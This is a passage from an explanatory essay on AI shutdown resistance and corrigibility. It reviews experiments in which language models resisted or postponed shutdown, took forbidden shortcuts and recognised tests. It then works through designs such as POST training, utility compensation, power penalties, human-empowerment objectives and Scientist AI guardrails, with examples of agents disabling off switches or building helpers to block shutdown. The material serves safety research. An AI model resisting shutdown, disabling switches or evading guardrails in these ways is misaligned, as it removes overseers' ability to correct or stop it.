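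Researchers at Google DeepMind then argued that the instructions were ambiguous. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown has conflicting orders, and it may be unclear which takes priority. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers also explained how to let the shutdown go ahead. It also disappeared when they told the models that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

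In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which offers AI safety courses, repeated part of this work with OpenAI's o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With wording based on DeepMind's, it never resisted in 100 runs. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the experiment confirms a large drop in resistance but doesn't show that the new wording eliminated it.

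Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from Palisade's results. The task involved no serious harm, the study used only one kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that has since addressed the narrow choice of tasks. The researchers took recordings of AI agents at work, cut the recordings off at different points, and inserted a request to stop. They then noted whether the model stopped, postponed, refused, asked for confirmation that the request came from its operator, or carried on working, which also counted as non-compliance. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

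| Collection | Non-compliance, all models | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 0.8% | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a command line) | 3.6% | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |
| SWE-chat (real developers' conversations) | 1.4% | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. On a strict reading of the expansion definition, these two were hardly ever agents, while Qwen was an agent in about one in nine of its command-line tests and not in the other two settings. Since Qwen was the same model throughout, it is much more natural to regard it as a single system and ask why it complied more often in some settings than in others.

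The low refusal rates also count against using the counting argument to predict what trained models do. If a model's goal were equally likely to favour any of the many ways of continuing to run, refusals should have been common. But developers had trained these models to follow instructions, so the result shows what training can do in familiar settings but doesn't show how an untrained or badly trained system would behave.

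Models may behave well because they recognize a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged more than 90% for the two benchmarks and 79% for the developers' conversations. Real records from ordinary use got 81%, so the tests based on conversations looked about as natural as real use to those two models.

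### Changing the instructions, the task and the stakes

A model might resist shutdown because it wants control or survival for its own sake, because it wants to finish its task, or because it is unsure which instruction to follow. We can tell these explanations apart because each leads us to expect different behavior when the circumstances change.

| Change | Control or survival for its own sake | Finishing the task | Unclear instructions |
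|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown clearly takes priority | Little change, unless instructions matter more to it | Falls if it treats this as part of the task | Falls to almost nothing |
| Somebody cancels the task | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| The model faces deletion, not just a pause | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Success matters more | Little change | Rises | May rise |

Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance in the maths experiment. This is what we would expect if unclear instructions caused the resistance, but it also fits the means-end argument. The ambiguity may have led a model to wrongly treat the maths as more important than the shutdown, and it would then have resisted as a means of doing what it thought people wanted.

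Of the six kinds of request in Biyani and colleagues' study, a message that the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three collections, as both of these explanations predict. In the developers' conversations, the non-compliance rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. A model with the goal of staying on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after a cancellation as before.

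Some of the models' own explanations also suggest that they kept working to finish the task. When Kimi K3 received another request to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, it took this as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses in the developers' conversations, the model said that the task came first. In 61% of the non-compliant responses, the model had already checked the request and found it genuine, so doubts about who sent it can't easily explain those.

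Such doubts explain many other cases, however. On Terminal-Bench, models called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant responses. In separate tests where models had no way to check a request, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and Fable 5's from 0% to 23%. The caution was sometimes justified, since a model that ignores a stranger's order to stop may be doing what its operator wants. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

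The threat of deletion didn't bring resistance back in DeepMind's tests, which is evidence against a strong desire to survive. It doesn't rule out a weak one, which the models' very clear instructions to comply may have outweighed.

The evidence on stakes fits the means-end argument less well. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included three tasks in which a machine or process was due to stop or pause, alongside others about matters such as money and computing time. Across all the tasks, telling models that success was critical did not change the rate of forbidden shortcuts, and framing the stakes as existential lowered it by half a percentage point. If models had been weighing the value of success against the rules, the rate should have risen. Vague rules did raise it, by 4.8 points. When the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 points. In 83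 of the 86 cases, the records supported the view that the model was trying to finish its task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official procedure before turning to the shortcut.

A test designed around survival would help. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes showing a model the same figures about an old system and a better replacement, once in the role of the old system, once as the replacement, and once with no stake in the decision. If the model favours its assigned system in both roles, misjudging the figures can't fully explain the difference, and there is no unfinished task that could. The model might still be acting a part, since the prompt assigns the role.

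The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in earlier work. In one study of 16 models facing shutdown in a crisis, a harmful act was the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the model may only have been solving the problem the scenario posed. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to other goals from simpler patterns of behavior that the scenarios provoke.

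Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given to the models in their instructions. A goal learned in training might lead to more resistance, and cancelling the current task wouldn't remove it. They also recorded only what happened after a shutdown request arrived, so a machine that persuaded its operators never to send one would have scored as fully compliant. Clark thinks a machine with benevolent goals might have a reason to attempt such persuasion.

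## Designing systems that accept correction and shutdown

A corrigible system is supposed to let people switch it off even when it could stop them. If every agent by definition acts to increase its control, a corrigible agent seems to be a contradiction in terms. An engineer who took the three-line argument seriously might conclude that nobody can build one, and stop trying.

Under the possession and steering definitions, an agent can accept correction and shutdown without contradiction. A program can control a company's whole computer network and hand it back when asked. It can also steer toward whatever its user last requested, even if that request was to stop.

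Under the expansion definition, a builder still has three options:

- build a capable system that doesn't act to increase its control, and accept that it isn't an "agent";
- keep the desire for control so weak that a request to stop outweighs it;
- build a system that tries to increase people's control instead of its own.

Accepting shutdown is only part of what people want from a corrigible system. In a 2015 list that Thorstad cites, Nate Soares and colleagues also want the system not to deceive or manipulate its programmers, to tend to repair safety measures that break, and to preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. A system that repairs its own off switch needs tools and access to the switch. A corrigible system therefore can't simply avoid having power, and its designers have to think about what it will use that power for.

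### Indifference to how long the system runs

Elliott Thornley, who proved that agents with certain preferences will reliably interfere with a shutdown button, has proposed avoiding this by designing systems to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST for short. A trajectory is one possible course of a system's operation, from when it starts until somebody shuts it down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the proposal on simple agents and on a small language model.

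"Preference" here describes behaviour. A system prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Under POST, a program that writes pages always picks 5 pages in a one-day run over 4 pages in a one-day run, but picks at random between 5 pages in a one-day run and 9 pages in a two-day run.

This is different from ranking the two lives equally. If the program ranked them equally, adding a tenth page to the longer life would make it prefer that life. Under POST, it still picks at random however many pages we add. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, which breaks one of the four premises of the expected utility theorem, so the program isn't an agent on a strict utility-based account.

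A program that resisted shutdown at random would be useless. But real actions usually make some running times more likely than others, and seldom fix the running time exactly. Suppose the staff want to switch the program off tonight. It can allow this, or use part of the day to resist and complete one page fewer.

| | Pages if off tonight | Pages if off tomorrow night | Chance of running tomorrow | Expected pages |
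|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 5 | 10 | 10% | 5.5 |
| Resist | 4 | 9 | 90% | 8.5 |

A program that maximizes expected pages will resist shutdown. A program that satisfies POST compares the two options separately for each length of life. If it will be off tonight, allowing shutdown gives it 5 pages instead of 4. If it will be off tomorrow night, allowing shutdown gives it 10 instead of 9. The only advantage of resisting is a better chance of the longer life. The program doesn't prefer the longer life to the shorter one, so it won't give up a page to improve that chance.

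This last step needs a further assumption, that a system with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. With some other conditions, Thornley proves a stronger result, Neutrality+. Cullen and colleagues explain that a system that satisfies it maximizes expected utility but treats the probability of each possible lifespan as fixed. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do will change when they die, and who might still plant an orchard but wouldn't give anything up to live longer.

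The argument works only if resisting shutdown would mean the program writes fewer pages today. If the program could write 6 pages today instead of 5 by moving to a faster computer that its staff can't reach, it would move to get the extra page. The staff then couldn't switch it off, even though it wasn't trying to avoid shutdown. The program would also ignore the risk of provoking a shutdown. If copying somebody else's work would give it 6 pages today but make the staff almost certain to switch it off, it would copy. In that case, at least, the staff could switch it off and retrain it.

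A less obvious problem arises when the program can make arrangements before it learns something. Suppose it will find out this evening whether tomorrow's job is 12 pages or nothing, with equal chances, and there is a 50% chance that the staff will switch it off tonight in either case. If it is still on tomorrow, it can expect 6 pages from the job. By giving up half a page of today's 5 pages, it could build a helper that will block the shutdown if the job is large. Given that the program is still on, the large job would then be twice as likely as the empty one, so it could expect 8 pages. If we weight both lengths equally, we apply Neutrality+ by adding the expected total if the program is shut down tonight to the expected total if it stays on. The sum is $5+11=16$ without the helper and $4.5+12.5=17$ with it. The program therefore builds the helper, although it wouldn't give up any work for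 one after learning which job it had.

### Training for indifference

Cullen and colleagues trained their agents by making them play many rounds in worlds that looked the same, without letting them remember which length of life they had chosen before. An agent moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed its shutdown. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earned it

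$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where $a$ is how often it has already chosen this length of life, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of this length, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the longer life in all of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, the formula multiplies its reward by $0.9^2=0.81$ if it chooses the longer life again, and by $0.9^{-2}\approx1.23$ if it chooses the shorter one. It therefore pays to vary the length. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, the best it can do is choose at random.

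On 200 grids not used in training, agents trained with this method chose between lengths nearly at random. Two versions scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a measure of randomness that runs from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths, while agents with ordinary rewards scored 0. The agents trained with this method also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, about 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the agents with ordinary rewards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept them from learning the training grids too closely. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned the same pattern from written descriptions of the grids. In 1,000 test cases it chose the longer life 436 times and the shorter one 564 times, and always took the best coin for that length.

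They then gave language models a chance to avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Models trained with ordinary rewards took it in 91% of 100 cases, and models trained with the new rewards in 47%. The fall is large, but 47% is about what we would expect from a model that treats the decision as a choice between a short life and a long one and picks at random. A model that satisfied Neutrality+ should never have influenced the overseer, since not doing so gave more reward for a life of any given length. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether training for POST leads to Neutrality+, and this result suggests that it may not do so by itself.

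Thorstad objects that the method makes systems less useful, a loss that AI researchers call a safety tax. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness separately for each length of life. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life and 100 in a long one. An agent that picks the length at random gets 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary one gets 100, but both count as perfectly useful on this measure. The loss grows without limit as more coins are added to the longer life.

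Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They cite Thornley's argument that systems satisfying Neutrality+ would be useful in that sense too, and they plan to test it. Part of the tax also seems unavoidable, because people worry about systems that delay their own shutdown whenever this would get more done. It would be better to let people delay the shutdown when they want more done.

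Such a program is a useful test of the expansion definition. It might constantly collect money, passwords and computing power, because these help it write more pages however long it runs. On a loose reading, a system counts as an agent even if it increases its control only as a means to something else. The program is then an agent that seeks power and accepts shutdown, which makes it a counterexample to the inference from "agents seek power" to "agents resist shutdown". On a strict reading, an agent puts control above everything else, so the program isn't an agent.

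### Compensation for being corrected

An older approach leaves the system as an ordinary utility maximizer and compensates it for the utility it loses when people correct it. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, applies this to a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, the public decides against petrol cars and presses a button, after which the agent loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent can delay the press by building nine cars in a step instead of ten and using the spare capacity for lobbying. Without the compensation, it lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect.

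Holtman's remedy is to add a one-off payment when somebody presses the button:

$$f=V_{\text{before}}-V_{\text{after}}$$

$V_{\text{before}}$ is what the agent could have expected under the old rewards if nobody had pressed the button, and $V_{\text{after}}$ is what it can expect under the new ones. If these are 20 and 10 points, the payment is 10. The agent gets those 10 points plus 10 from its new work, for the same total of 20 as if nobody had pressed the button. With this payment, the simulated agent stopped lobbying and switched to electric cars when the button was pressed. Soares and colleagues had shown in 2015 that their own designs of this type gave an agent no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour in the systems it builds. Holtman proves that the new design avoids this problem in a large class of simulated worlds.

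The compensating reward removes only the incentives that come from the change in rewards. The agent will still press or disable the button if doing so raises production by 1%, and will leave it alone if doing so lowers production by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends building the button so that interfering with it uses up resources. The agent also plans roughly as if nobody will ever press the button, so it might begin a ten-year project just before it is shut down.

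Wanting to stay corrigible can give an agent a reason to seek power. Holtman's agent sometimes has to defend its own corrigibility. In one simulation, a visiting cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it will delete the payment rule. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then goes back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its own rewards, it holds out until the cat offers about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that, in a world like ours, an agent with too high a penalty might devote a lot of resources to protecting its rewards against unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites. Such an agent would also be easy to blackmail.

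### Penalties for gaining power

Designers can also make power expensive. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner introduces a method called attainable utility preservation. It gives a system some auxiliary goals besides its real task, and penalizes any action that changes how well the system could achieve them. In a simple form, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

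$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for the task and $N$ is the number of auxiliary goals. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the system could earn from auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the most it could earn after doing nothing for one step. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a delivery robot can enter three of the five rooms in a building, and it has one auxiliary goal for each room, worth 1 point if the robot can enter that room and 0 if it can't. Picking up a master key raises two of the five values by 1, an average change of 0.4. If $\lambda$ is 10, the penalty for picking up the key is 4 points, so the robot will leave the key alone if having it would earn only 3 extra points for deliveries.

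Turner tested the method in small grid worlds and in larger ones based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. In both, it made agents more careful not to destroy options. It worked even with randomly generated auxiliary goals, so designers didn't need to list everything they wanted to protect.

The simple formula can fail badly with an off switch. Suppose the staff will switch the robot off at noon unless it cuts a wire. Just before noon, cutting the wire makes a large difference to what the robot could achieve, so the penalty is large. Cutting it at nine o'clock makes almost no difference, because a robot that did nothing at nine could still cut the wire at ten. The robot will therefore cut it at nine to avoid the large penalty. Designers can prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing all morning, but then they have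 to define "doing nothing", which is difficult if, for example, the machine is driving a car.

The penalty also applies to losses of power. If the staff ask the robot to switch itself off, and doing nothing would leave it running, obeying removes its ability to achieve any of the auxiliary goals. The penalty for this could be larger than the penalty for picking up the master key. The method therefore works better with a switch that people operate themselves.

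Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out the more basic limitation that the method measures what the system can do, not what people can do. If the robot cannot enter the owner's study, dropping the only key to the study down a drain changes none of the robot's own abilities, so it receives no penalty even though the owner is locked out.

### Increasing people's control

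One solution is to make people's power the goal. In earlier designs, a system tried to increase the empowerment of a single user, measured in bits. The trouble is that a user with twenty lamps to switch on and off has a great deal of empowerment and may have little use for it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead. They measure a person's power as

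$$W=\log_2\sum_g V_g^{2}$$

where $V_g$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they had it. Somebody who can choose between two certain results has $\log_2(1+1)=1$ bit. Somebody who can only choose between two coin tosses, which lead to four different results, has $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options.

The system doesn't need information about the person's goals. In a small simulation, a locked door stood between a person and the rest of a grid. The robot had no information about where the person was trying to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

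The measure also allows for human error. A robot that only maximized empowerment would offer as many options as possible, while a robot using this measure stops adding options when more would cause too many mistakes. In a simple case, the measure is highest at about $e^{\beta}-1$ options, where $\beta$ describes how reliably the person chooses. For $\beta=3$ this is 19 options, but the person would get the one they meant only about 53% of the time. Many people would probably prefer 5 options, which would raise that to 83%, even though this scores lower on the measure, at 1.8 bits instead of 2.4.

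A system with this goal may still gather power, because having more resources lets it do more for people. In the simulation, the robot needed the key to open the door. Heitzig and Potham also describe a robot that does research to help someone and shares everything it finds. If only the robot can understand some of the results, it will gain more power than the person does, even though its goal is not to gain power for itself.

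Shutdown is the hardest case. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either one. They expect it will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can't help anybody. If it considers itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button as well.

As a rough example, suppose a person can achieve eight goals with the robot's help (3 bits of power) and two without it (1 bit). A working destroy button would add a ninth option today, raising the person's power to 3.17 bits, a gain of 0.17. If there is a 10% chance that the person will press it, their expected power tomorrow falls by $0.1\times2=0.2$ bits. The robot disables the button because this loss exceeds the gain. If the chance were 5%, the loss would be 0.1 bits and the robot would leave the button working.

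Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether this behaviour is undesirable, since the robot does it only when that increases people's power overall. But the robot acts on its own estimate of how helpful it is. People need an off switch most when that estimate is wrong, and a robot that greatly overrates its help is the most likely to disable the switch. Heitzig and Potham also expect that a robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if the truth would make them less able to achieve their goals. That would conflict with the requirement that a corrigible system not manipulate people.

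Ram Potham and Max Harms have proposed making corrigibility a system's only goal, instead of hoping that it will follow from another goal. The system would then have no separate task that might give it a reason to keep running. Its designers would still have to specify who may correct it and what it should do when those people disagree.

Disagreements also matter when power is the goal, because helping one person can harm another. Suppose two neighbours share a workshop and each has two options (1 bit). A robot that served only one of them would give that neighbour the only key, which would give them four options (2 bits) and leave the other neighbour with one (0 bits).

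To prevent this, Heitzig and Potham give each person a score of $-2^{-W}$ and add up the scores. (Their full formula also adjusts the total to spread power more evenly over time.) If the robot keeps the key, the total is $-\tfrac12-\tfrac12=-1$. Giving it away would lower the total to $-\tfrac14-1=-1.25$, so the robot refuses. Under this scoring, a person who already has at least one bit can never gain enough to make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options.

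The robot will still impose smaller losses. If two people have ten options each, it will take one option from the first to give two to the second. It will also reduce one person's options from eight to four in order to raise another's from two to four. A government might defend the second trade as fair, but the person who lost half their options might want to correct the robot. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive much of the scoring from explicit principles, so people who reject one of them can see what they are rejecting. One principle is that a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement.

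### Systems that answer questions

The remaining approach is to build systems that aren't agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, which would be designed to understand the world without pursuing any goal in it. One part develops theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They suggest using it to help scientists, to check the actions of other AI systems, and to help people build more advanced AI safely.

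An agent needs several things to be dangerous, and designers can try to remove any of them. Bengio and colleagues mention limiting an agent's knowledge to one field, reducing the actions it can take, and preventing it from planning far ahead. Scientist AI would instead have broad knowledge but no goals. Removing one of these things may be enough as long as nobody puts it back. But a company could write a short program that repeatedly queries Scientist AI for the action that would most increase profits and then carries it out. This would turn a system without goals into part of an agent, much as the separate planning and prediction systems in Carlsmith's example together form an agent.

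Answers can also influence events without such a program. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, but customers would rush to withdraw their money if they read that it was in danger. A system that learned to make its forecasts come true might predict failure. Bengio and colleagues would have it predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. It would then answer 20%, and couldn't make the forecast more accurate by frightening customers. However, 20% may be wrong once people have read the forecast.

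Under the possession definition, even this system might be an agent, because different answers can lead to different futures. Under the steering definition, it isn't one as long as it doesn't choose answers for their effects. Bengio and colleagues call it non-agentic, meaning that it doesn't pursue goals, which is a claim about its internal workings that has to be checked. They suggest several safeguards against hidden goals, such as keeping the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. They also expect more computing power to make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training objective, but this depends on the objective being the right one.

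As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. Two problems seem likely. First, a guardrail that misses one harmful plan in a hundred would give little protection against an agent that could keep submitting new versions. If the misses are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 harmful versions would get through. Second, a system can resist shutdown by carrying on with its work. Each step might look harmless, so the guardrail would also need information about whether someone had asked the system to stop.

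### What the choice of definition changes

A rule about shutdown can avoid the word "agent". Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has announced a team to build superintelligent systems that are subordinate, controllable and designed to serve human interests. A code of conduct for such systems could rank human control above finishing a task. It could require every model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules.

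These requirements would apply to a model whether or not anyone regards it as an agent. They would also address the means-end argument directly, because a model that ranks human control above its task has no reason to keep running against its operators' wishes to finish it. Researchers would need to test whether training can produce models that reliably follow this ranking.

A definition could still cause harm if it misled designers. An engineering team that treated "nobody can build a corrigible agent" as a finding about machines, rather than a consequence of the definition, might drop a promising design such as Thornley's. Or it might spend its whole budget on physical barriers because it assumed that every capable system would resist its operators.

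The opposite mistake is to label a system a non-agent and then stop checking it. Suppose a company tests every agent for shutdown resistance before release and uses the expansion definition to decide which systems are agents. Its travel-booking program has never tried to gain control, so the company classes it as a non-agent and skips the test. But the test might have been the first time the program had anything to gain by resisting. To apply the label correctly, the company needs to know how the program responds to attempted shutdown, which is what the skipped test would have examined.
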